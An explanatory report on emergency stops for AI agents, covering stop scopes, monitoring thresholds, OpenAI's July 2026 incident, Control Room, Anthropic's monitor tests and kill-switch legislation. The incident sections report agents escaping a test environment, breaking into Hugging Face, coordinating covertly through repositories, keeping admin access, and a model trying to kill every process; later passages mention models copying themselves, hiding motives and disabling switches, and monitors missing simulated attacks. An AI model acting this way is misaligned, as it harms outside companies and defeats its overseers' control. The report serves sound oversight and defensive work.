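A thief who unlocks a phone that can approve payments can use it to approve them. Limiting answers to the owner's account, as GitHub does, doesn't help if the phone is already signed in to that account. Anthropic offers an additional control for Claude Code called Trusted Devices, currently in beta. The user has to register each device, and the last sign-in can be no more than 18 hours old. After that, the user confirms their presence with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey.

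The owner of a lost device can revoke its access immediately by removing it from her account page. If she can't sign in, an administrator can sign her out everywhere and revoke all her devices at once. But the control is off by default, and when an organisation turns it on, sessions already running stay unprotected until they end. OpenClaw similarly ends a device's old access when the device is removed or paired again.

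Removing a lost phone prevents new approvals from it but does not necessarily undo earlier ones. A thief may have approved an action that has not started yet, or chosen "always allow" for a scheduled job. The owner should stop any run the phone could have influenced, remove the phone, and then review the approvals and permissions given from it since she last had it. She may have to do this from her laptop, so at least one device besides the phone must be able to stop runs and remove devices.

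### Testing with two devices

Someone evaluating a product can check most of this with two devices and the harmless tool from the earlier stop test. The tool records what happened in an outside log, and both screens should match that log.

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Allow on one device and deny on the other at nearly the same moment | Both devices show the same winner, and the log matches it |
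| Press a leftover "Allow" button after denying on the other device | No new log entry, and a message that the request was already denied |
| Press "Allow" with the phone in flight mode, then reconnect after the deadline | No log entry, and the request shows as expired |
| Restart the server while a request is open, then press "Allow" | No action starts from the old request |
| Change the script after approving it but before it starts | The script does not run |
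| Allow the action, then press Stop before it starts | No log entry, and both devices show that Stop blocked the action |

The last test needs careful timing because an approved action may start within a fraction of a second. A small program can send the approval and then the Stop, lengthening the gap slightly with each trial. As in the earlier stop test, only some trials count, in this case those where the Stop reached the server after the approval but before the action was scheduled to start.

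## Who may stop an agent, how widely and how fast

A shop with one agent can let whoever is nearest press Stop. An organisation with dozens of agents must decide in advance who may stop which agents, which signals stop one automatically, how much else stops with it, and who may restart it. If staff have to work this out during an emergency, the agent keeps running while they do.

### Who may stop and who may restart

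The shop in the earlier examples could divide the authority like this:

| Who | May stop alone | May restart |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone using the agent | Their own run | Their own run, after checking what it did |
| The employee on duty | Any run or agent | A run stopped by a confirmed false alarm |
| The owner or her deputy | Every agent on the account | Anything, with a second person's consent if payments are involved |
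| An automatic monitor | One run | Nothing |
| The agent itself | Its own run | Nothing |

Everyone in the table can stop something without asking a colleague. Restarting takes more authority, since it can bring the original problem back. The owner needs a deputy for when she can't be reached. The plan should also include an emergency contact at the mail company, since only that company controls its queue.

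In a larger organisation, these decisions may fall to several teams. OpenAI says in its technical report on a security incident in July 2026 that it intends to clarify who makes such decisions, including whether to pause or end the activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve restoration.

### How much one stop covers

MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator choose among four scopes for a stop. The second column gives MuleSoft's advice on when to use each scope, and the other columns apply that advice to the shop.

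| Scope | When to use it | Effect on the faulty mailing | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | One call has gone wrong | Blocks one call, but the agent can make another | Nothing |
| Session | One conversation has gone wrong | Blocks further calls for the mailing | Other work in the same conversation |
| Agent | The fault affects the agent's behaviour generally | Also blocks the agent's other conversations | That agent's healthy work |
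| Account (MuleSoft says "tenant") | A serious emergency | Blocks every agent the shop runs | Order tracking, refunds and everything else |

MuleSoft enforces the stop at its model proxies, the gateways that carry traffic between agents and models. It says that once an operator quarantines an agent, no proxy will carry its traffic, other agents will refuse its requests, and automatic retries will fail. That should end the model calls, but the shop's mailing script contacts the mail company directly and may not use a proxy. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the product also blocks the credentials an agent needs. This would stop the script only if those credentials include the mail key. These are all the vendor's claims, and a buyer can check them with the stop test described earlier.

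How widely to stop an agent depends on the cause of the error. If the owner typed the wrong date into one conversation, stopping that session is enough. If the date came from a shared document, every agent that has read the document may be repeating the error. When nobody knows the cause, staff can stop the whole agent, then check its sessions and release the healthy ones.

### Signals that stop an agent automatically

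Step limits and spending caps already stop a run without waiting for a person. The shop could add a rule to end any run that sends 30 emails without approval. This would have stopped the faulty mailing at 30 emails, although it could not have detected the wrong date. It would also interrupt every legitimate mailing that the owner had not approved in advance.

Suspicious behaviour is harder to define than a number of emails. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity. Examples are trying to get around a boundary, coordinating with other agents without authorisation, and getting around another company's security controls.

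OpenAI also monitors some of the agents that its customers build. Its guide for developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that another system reviews the agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation. This works only if the customer's software uses certain features that preserve the conversation between requests, so that OpenAI can recognise the next request as a continuation and block it. Without those features, the customer can receive an alert but the conversation continues. Requests through an older interface, Chat Completions, trigger neither alerts nor blocking. Signing up for alerts does not turn on automatic stopping, so buyers need to ask how their product connects to OpenAI.

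A value of "true" in the alert's "request_paused" field confirms that OpenAI has registered a block, but not that execution has stopped. The monitor's review runs alongside the agent's work, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. OpenAI tells developers to send no further actions for the affected conversation, not to retry automatically, and to check their own records of what the tools did.

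### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of waiting

A monitor that stops agents too readily interrupts healthy work, while one that waits for certainty lets harm continue. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check an alarm. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, H the harm that an immediate stop would prevent during those ten minutes, and F the cost of interrupting a healthy run. Stopping first is cheaper on average when

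p × H > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + H).

At about 17 emails a minute, the shop's agent would send about 170 more wrong emails in ten minutes. If each costs £2 to put right, H is £340. If interrupting a healthy run costs £20, the threshold is 20/360, or about 6%, so the shop should stop the run even if more than nine in ten such alarms are false.

A narrow stop is valuable partly because it lets people act on weaker evidence. MuleSoft gives the example of a faulty agent working beside twelve healthy ones. If stopping each healthy agent also costs £20, an account-wide stop loses the shop £240 on them whether or not the alarm is real. That stop is then worthwhile only if the chance of a real problem is above 72%.

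Real problems are rare, so even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 runs go wrong, and that the monitor flags nine of them along with 1% of the healthy runs. It then raises about 109 alarms, of which only nine, or about 8%, are real. In the shop's case, an 8% chance that an alarm is real is enough to justify automatically stopping one run, but far too low to justify automatically stopping the whole account.

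The calculation leaves out the effect on staff, who may start dismissing alarms when 100 out of 109 are false. OpenAI encountered a similar problem with a model built to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses the session and alerts the user, who can continue the work after a false alarm. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt less often. Letting users decide is quick, but they want the task finished and may be too willing to call an alarm false, so someone else should decide when the alarm is severe.

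MuleSoft says that a false alarm wastes only a few seconds with its product, because a single Restore command returns the agent to its previous state. That may be true of the downtime, but it leaves out the time someone needs to determine that the alarm was false.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents in security tests at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests were part of ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's technical report describes in unusual detail what it took to stop them.

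OpenAI could have stopped an earlier run on June 27, when a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal server to leave messages for one another. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They had found the right run and understood part of what it was doing, so better detection alone might not have changed their decision.

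The break-in at Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13, several days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. The stop therefore came too late to prevent the break-in, though it could limit further damage. Times in the table are in UTC.

| When | What happened | What it shows about finding everything |
|---|---|---|
| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool reported unusual activity by internal accounts | An alert may describe a symptom without identifying the run behind it |
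| July 19, 17:37 | Responders began stopping active ExploitGym runs | Ending the runs did not remove what the agents had created |
| July 20, first hours | Responders ended six pods (groups of containers), disabled 311 repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts | Each kind of leftover needed its own search |
| July 20 | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from starting and cut back network access | Stopping current runs does not prevent new ones |
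| By July 23 | Staff had reported all workloads using the model's family shut down, and OpenAI had locked the model files | The same model may be running in jobs unrelated to the alert |
| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and inference (generating output) for the main model and models derived from it | A stop may have to cover a model's descendants |
| July 29 | OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family | A copy that handles little traffic is easy to miss |

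Responders stopped the first run five hours and 34 minutes after the alert on July 19. During that time, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys for internal systems, took full control of a server, and created a new administrator account. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 on July 20, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs. The agents had made the pods and accounts themselves and used the 311 repositories to exchange messages. A list of running evaluations would not necessarily have included any of these pods, accounts, or repositories.

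Stopping a single model would not have been enough. Two models took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and on July 19, agents running on a third model regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage. The key material let them create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them, so deleting old accounts would not have kept them out. OpenAI began rebuilding the affected systems.

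The last two dates show how uncertain a reported shutdown can be. OpenAI does not say what, if anything, was still running on July 25, two days after the reports that all the workloads were down. The checkpoint found on July 29 had gone unnoticed for six days after those reports and ten days after the alert. Staff looking for the largest users of computing power would probably have missed it. A list of every copy of a model, including idle copies, would have been a better starting point.

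### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

OpenAI published new rules for its research in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), they work in two stages:

1. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity.
2. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

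The second rule makes pausing the default, so staff must pause a run unless they can show that the alarm was false. On June 27, staff decided they did not need to stop the run. The network scanning was real, so a strict reading of the new rule would have required a pause if the alert counted as severe enough. But "false positive" is ambiguous. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, so someone could accept that it happened and still call the alarm false.

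On July 19 the security tool had already raised its alert, so only the second half-hour would have applied. A pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. This again assumes that staff would have treated the alert as severe, though it came from a tool that watches accounts and did not initially point to a model.

Together, the rules allow about an hour between the monitor's first sign of trouble and a pause, not counting the time before the monitor detects anything. An hour may be reasonable when several teams have to investigate a complex research system, but the shop's script would send all 400 emails in about 24 minutes. A business should base its own limit on how quickly its agents can do serious harm.

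When announced, OpenAI's rules required monitoring of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more capable Astra models, the rules required monitoring of all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring increases the computing needed for the monitored work by roughly 20%.

The evidence that the rules work is still limited. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI made that judgement after the breach, when it knew what to look for, and a page is only useful if someone acts on it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests of the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. These tests can show whether an alert would appear, but not how people would respond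 to it. The outside evidence comes from Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), which examined the monitoring as it stood up to July 21, before later changes.

The monitors also rely partly on a model's written reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, points to research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

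### Control Room and automatic shutdown

Responders need a quick way to stop a research job once they decide to. In *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, Olivier (2026) lists an alert that did not lead to the expected stop among OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures. In November 2026 the company announced a central system for stopping jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks model workloads across the research infrastructure and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

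The mechanism resembles the stop flag described earlier. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that temporarily stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI wants to reduce it to zero. By November the system covered all frontier research, and OpenAI was adding other research jobs.

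The 30-minute rules allow an hour, and 35 seconds is only about 1% of that, so a faster decision would again save more time than a faster stop. Control Room's central tracking of jobs may be its larger benefit, since OpenAI spent ten days in July finding everything it had to shut down.

The 35 seconds refer only to model output, so a full halt would still require ending processes and revoking credentials.

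OpenAI also wants to depend less on staff being available. The technical report says the company is working on infrastructure to end an evaluation if the paged staff do not respond within a short time. This resembles a dead-man's control on a train, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go. Axios quotes a more ambitious goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". 凤凰网 reports that by November the monitors could raise an alert or pause a task directly, depending on the risk. OpenAI says a stop should take effect within 35 seconds, but that limit does not show how often an automatic decision to stop would be right.

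### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic also uses AI models to monitor other models, but Axios reports that the company has focused more on testing whether the monitors can detect sabotage than on automatic shutdown. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes monitoring that can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert people.

In Anthropic's test, the monitors examined 40 simulated attacks ten times each. They never caught 20 of the attacks and caught eight every time. The other 12 were caught in some trials and missed in others. Axios gives the company's headline figure as 50% caught, but that counts an attack as caught if the monitor noticed it even once in ten attempts. In a single attempt the average must lie between 23% and 47%, depending on whether the monitor caught those 12 attacks once or nine times each:

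(8 × 10 + 12 × 1) / 400 = 23%, and (8 × 10 + 12 × 9) / 400 = 47%.

A real attack may give a monitor only one chance. The simulated attacks were designed for the test, so the figures don't show how often the monitors miss ordinary misbehaviour. Opus 4.6 is also no longer a recent model. Still, a rule that starts a 30-minute clock when an alert arrives does nothing about an attack that produces no alert. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

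The companies have also responded differently to incidents. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, which Forlini describes as its first pause in development over safety. Anthropic says it does not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that Anthropic found evidence that its models had also breached real-world systems during evaluations.

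The published evidence does not show which company could stop a dangerous run sooner. OpenAI has set time limits and described a mechanism for stopping jobs, while Anthropic's figures measure detection. A fair comparison would need both companies to report how often they detect the same kinds of attack and how long they take to stop them.

### Using a stop to disable a service

A control that can stop every agent is also a target for anyone who wants to shut down the business. An attacker could steal an operator's login, or send an agent messages designed to make its behaviour look suspicious and trigger an automatic stop.

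If Control Room breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, the research systems it covers refuse all requests for model output until it is working again. Nobody can therefore free a dangerous job by attacking Control Room, but a successful attack could halt all the research it covers. This tradeoff is probably right for security experiments, but a hospital using an agent to sort urgent messages would need a backup, such as sending the messages straight to staff.

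Agents can misuse a stop too. While OpenAI was testing its long-running model with the new safeguards, the model responded to hanging commands by trying to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect, and OpenAI rated the incident as low severity. In a shared system, the same command could have ended other people's work. An agent should therefore have permission to stop only the processes in its own run.

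The shop can limit such misuse without requiring several people to agree to every stop. An automatic monitor could be allowed to stop only single runs, and an account-wide stop could require a recent login and immediately notify everyone else who can order one. If the monitor stops five runs in ten minutes, someone should find out whether the agent is faulty or an outsider is provoking the alarms.

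### Restarting and keeping a record

OpenAI had stopped and restarted its security tests once before the Hugging Face break-in. On July 5, after agents had taken over an internal server, OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It then rebuilt the server, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8. The leaders responsible for incident response had not realized that the agents were sharing information with one another.

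Before restarting an agent, someone should be able to explain why it went wrong and which fault they have repaired. After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed workloads one by one and set conditions on their network access, instructions and monitoring. ExploitGym stayed off, and even lower-risk security tests did not restart automatically. For the long-running model, OpenAI restored limited access only after replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

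MuleSoft's Restore command suits a confirmed false alarm, when the agent should continue as before. Using it after a real fault carries the same risk as resuming a paused run, so the shop should start a new run instead. OpenAI's service for developers offers no general way to resume a conversation that its monitor has stopped, which is safer after a real fault but makes false alarms more disruptive.

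Whoever approves a restart needs a reliable record of the stop. MuleSoft says its product logs who intervened and when, the scope of the intervention, and what the stop affected. A digital fingerprint links each entry to the one before it, so later changes are detectable. OpenAI warns that its alerts are not a complete audit history, and the reason for an alert may be missing, so customers have to keep their own records.

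A useful log would also include decisions not to stop. For June 27, it would show who made the decision, what they knew and what new evidence should make them reconsider. After a stop, the log should record the time of the last effect, anything staff later find still running, and who approved the restart and why.

MuleSoft recommends rehearsing a stop and a restore on an agent that is not in live use. The organiser could make the drill more realistic by holding it outside office hours and leaving one idle copy of the agent off the list given to the responders. The organiser should measure how long the responders take to decide and how long the stop takes to work, and record whether they find the unlisted copy.

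## What laws and proposed laws require

Few laws yet require an emergency stop for AI, and most of the American proposals of 2026 target the developers of the largest models. The shop owner in the earlier examples would probably have no duty under any of these proposals, but an order to her model provider could stop her agent along with those of the provider's other customers.

### A trading rule that names what to cancel

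Since January 2018, Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. In an emergency, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. An unexecuted order is an offer to buy or sell that has not yet resulted in a trade. The rule does not cover completed trades, so it stops applying at the commit point, when an order results in a trade.

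The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise, it could cancel all orders but not just those from one faulty program. Compliance staff must have either direct access to the kill function or constant contact with somebody who has it.

A companion regulation, 2017/584, requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member firm's unexecuted orders when the firm asks and can't cancel them itself for technical reasons. The equivalent for the shop would be requiring the mail company to clear the shop's queue on request.

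Cancelling orders does not stop the algorithm, which could immediately submit new ones unless the firm blocks them. The rule is also easier to follow in trading than it would be for agents, because a trading firm connects to a known set of regulated venues that handle orders in similar ways. An agent may use a mail company, a payment company and a dozen other services, some of which offer no way to cancel a request.

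### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty to provide a stop button. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure. The provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can intervene or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The procedure must let the system halt in a safe state, which is also the aim in the machinery standards.

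An agent that screens job applicants would normally be covered, while one that tells customers about a late delivery would not. Even for covered systems, the Act requires these measures only "as appropriate and proportionate". It sets no time limit for the halt and does not define what counts as a halt, so a provider has to decide whether background jobs and queued requests are part of the system.

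The same paragraph of Article 14 gives the overseer the power to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. Because the Act lists this separately from the power to stop the system, a button that only discards output would be hard to defend as a stop button.

The business using the system must assign people with the necessary training and authority to oversee it. If the business has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. National market surveillance authorities can order corrective action or have the system withdrawn, and their decisions can be challenged in court. A provider that fails to meet its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

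Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

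In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or similar connection and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Department of Homeland Security would update both definitions every year.

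The department would have 90 days after enactment to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference (generating output)
- end users' access to the system
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down.

The bill does not define "shut down", but it directs the department to consider a graduated approach, in which a company might first slow a model, disable one of its capabilities or move customers to an earlier version.

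The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of the four actions after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Some of these incidents involve serious harm, such as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. But a model could also trigger an order without causing any harm, by interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. The last condition is very broad, because an agent that misreads its instructions could be said to pursue an unintended goal.

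The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This might exclude incidents like the one that drew attention to the bill, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The department could argue that the testing ended once the agents left the controlled environment, but nothing in the bill's text establishes this. The draft is timestamped July 13, and OpenAI disclosed the break-in only days before the bill was introduced on July 23, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. The drafters may therefore not have had such a case in mind.

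A company that receives an order must, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its activity records, warn affected users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must then check this through an audit, activity data, an inspection or another forensic review. This is close to the outside evidence recommended earlier for a stop test, but the bill sets no limit in seconds or minutes for the stop itself.

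The later deadlines are more precise:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 15 days of learning of an incident | The company reports it to the department |
| Within 48 hours of an order | The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
| Within 5 days of that request | The Secretary decides; no answer counts as a refusal |
| Within 60 days of the order | The company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review it |

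The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. A company that waited the full 48 hours to appeal and kept its model running until the Secretary's decision five days later could owe $140 million.

Under the bill, a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company might therefore face no penalty for a kill switch that failed in an emergency, provided it repaired the switch in time. Customers might never learn of the failure either, because the bill exempts non-public information in companies' submissions from freedom of information laws.

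The bill was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in 2026. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Other bills in Congress

The same deadline applies to Senate bill 5417 and to the AI Emergency Button Act, which Republican Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced on September 24. Feldgoise and colleagues cite both among proposals for switches that could rapidly interrupt an AI system or restrict the activity causing harm. Restricting activity is a much weaker measure than halting it. For instance, blocking a customer's account restricts activity, but a background job started from that account may continue. Companies following these bills should therefore check first what must stop under the final wording and who can order it.

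*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes another proposal, the bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, which was introduced on September 15 and deals specifically with agents. It would have NIST develop standards, guidelines and best practices for controlling them. Such standards could supply the technical definitions that a general duty to "shut down" lacks.

### California's vetoed bill and its return

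California's legislature passed a more precise definition in 2024, in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the model's training, the model itself if the developer controlled it, and all derived models that the developer controlled.

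Including training and derived models looks far-sighted now, because OpenAI had to stop both in July 2026. But the definition did not cover the scripts, queued jobs and credentials that an agent leaves behind. It also left out copies that other people control, which a developer could hardly be expected to switch off.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that it singled out large, expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. A narrower law, SB 53, followed in 2025. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly noted that its shutdown provision would require only disclosure and would not require developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down a model.

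Newsom returned to the idea on September 18, 2026, with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order gave a state agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, including a requirement for a "kill switch" whose effectiveness an independent organisation would verify on an ongoing basis. It does not define a kill switch, set a trigger or penalty, or impose any duty on AI companies.

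The recommendations appeared on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system. The House bill has no such condition. The recommendations would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

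Independent verification is probably the most useful part of the plan, since a company testing its own switch has a reason to choose easy tests. But outside auditors may not be fully independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that they are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The panel therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies hire them.

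These are still recommendations. Lawmakers can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Any bill would have to settle what counts as an emergency, how a company can appeal, and what the penalty is for refusing.

### Guidance from Singapore, NIST and China

Singapore published a voluntary governance framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access, require human approval at important points and have a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. The framework covers more of what an agent does than the bills about large models do, but it has no penalties or required tests.

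NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), also voluntary, recommends that organisations have mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and that they decide in advance who is responsible for using them. The framework applies to AI in general, and NIST began a separate initiative on standards for agents in early 2026.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI bind services offered to the public. A provider that discovers illegal content must act promptly, such as by stopping its generation, stopping its transmission and removing it. The measures thus treat generation and transmission as separate steps, which most of the American proposals do not. But they cover harmful content, so they do little when an agent causes harm by making a payment or deleting a file.

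### Whether hiding output would be enough

Most of these texts were not written to distinguish halting an agent from hiding its output, so the last column is an interpretation of their wording. No court has ruled on the question.

| Rule | What has to stop | Could a company comply by hiding output? |
|---|---|---|
| EU trading rule | Unexecuted orders at the trading venues | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The high-risk system, in a safe state | Probably not |
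| AI Kill Switch Act | Whatever the order specifies | Possibly, if the order covers only users' access; no, if it covers inference |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training, and the models the developer controls | No |
| California's 2026 recommendations | The model | It depends on how a future law defines shutdown |
| China's 2023 measures | Illegal content | Possibly, because stopping transmission is one of the listed actions |

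Under the AI Kill Switch Act, what an order stops can depend on its wording. If the Secretary ordered a provider to end users' access, the provider could lock everyone out while background jobs continued on its servers. An order to stop inference would end those jobs, but a mailing script already running on a customer's computer would keep sending email.

Of the rules in the table, only the trading rule clearly covers requests that another company already holds. None of the AI rules requires Khan's fourth promise, that nothing takes effect after the caller has been told the run is over. A business that needs this assurance has to write it into its contracts with suppliers.

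### The case for a government power to stop AI

A bill by Representatives Lieu and Moran would let the government order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill's text is narrower, allowing such an order only after a covered incident has occurred. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu's office quotes him saying that advanced models are already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies".

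The companies' own incentives provide a stronger argument. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that they are "just not aligned" with using a kill switch, even where one would be trivial to build, because a company loses money and competitive position in a shutdown. Someone outside the company would not face those losses, but an official would know less about the system and depend on the company for most of the evidence. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, points out that whoever decides may have to do so before having all the information.

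DW reports that the proposal also seeks incident reports and preserved forensic evidence, so that others can find out why a system failed. These records would be useful even if nobody ever issued a shutdown order. Lawsuits under existing law allow some accountability after an incident, but they come too late to stop it. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

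DW also notes that the House bill would rely on profit-driven companies to cooperate. The fines are meant to secure that cooperation, but they are a much smaller share of the largest firms' revenue. A company at the bill's $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so a $20 million daily fine would be ruinous. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the fine while keeping 85% of that revenue. The government could then ask a court to force compliance, but that takes time.

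### The case against it

A shutdown would also stop everything that depends on the model. McEachran warns that this could disrupt work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. The House bill directs the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. But when the department issues an order, the bill requires only that the action be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. That requirement does not clearly cover the harm to a hospital or bank that loses the service. Customers would receive a warning only "to the extent practicable".

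A government might also abuse this power by using a broadly worded trigger, or threatening to use it, against a company it dislikes. Under the House bill, the first appeal goes to the official who issued the order, and the model stays off in the meantime. The bill requires a report to Congress and allows a court to review the order, but sets no expiry date for the order. If orders expired automatically after, say, seven days and could be renewed only with a court's permission, the government could still respond quickly, but it would be harder to impose a long shutdown without good reason.

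Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (November 2026) discusses three state and federal proposals, none of which was law at the time, and criticises undefined triggers and untested controls. The House bill defines its triggers, so its more serious problem is how much they cover. The criticism of undefined triggers applies better to California, where a future law still has to define an emergency.

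The most difficult objection is that a shutdown order to one company would not reach copies of its model on other people's servers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot switch off the copies that other people run. A model might also copy itself. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch.

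Stopping such copies would require controls on the computers that run them. Nitzberg suggests that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if none arrived. Withholding the message would stop any model on those chips, regardless of who had started it. The system would also increase the risk of abuse and accidents, because whoever controlled the signal, or a fault in it, could halt every data centre that used it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, outlines the technical measures governments would need not just for single incidents but for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI development and deployment.

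Vermeer thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. That supports a modest law requiring companies to prove they can stop the systems they run, and weakens the case for building a control into every chip. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School adds that even a good switch is of little use to a company that has not decided beforehand how it will respond.

### Turning an order into a stop

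The House bill would leave the person drafting an order to answer questions that Feldgoise and colleagues want answered before a shutdown.

| Question | What the House bill provides | What the order would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the incident originate? | A finding that a covered incident has occurred | The accounts, runs and model versions involved |
| What is the least disruptive way to halt it? | A requirement that the action be proportionate | The narrowest action likely to work, and when to move to a broader one |
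| Who controls that action, and how can officials reach them? | Authority over the covered company | Contacts at that company, and at any cloud, mail or payment company whose help is needed |
| How will anyone verify the result? | Confirmation by the company, followed by an audit | The logs to check, and the time by which activity must end |

The third row is the biggest problem for stopping agents. The Secretary could order a large model provider to act, but the bill gives no emergency power over a mail company that only holds an agent's messages in its queue. Officials would have to ask for the company's help or find another legal basis.

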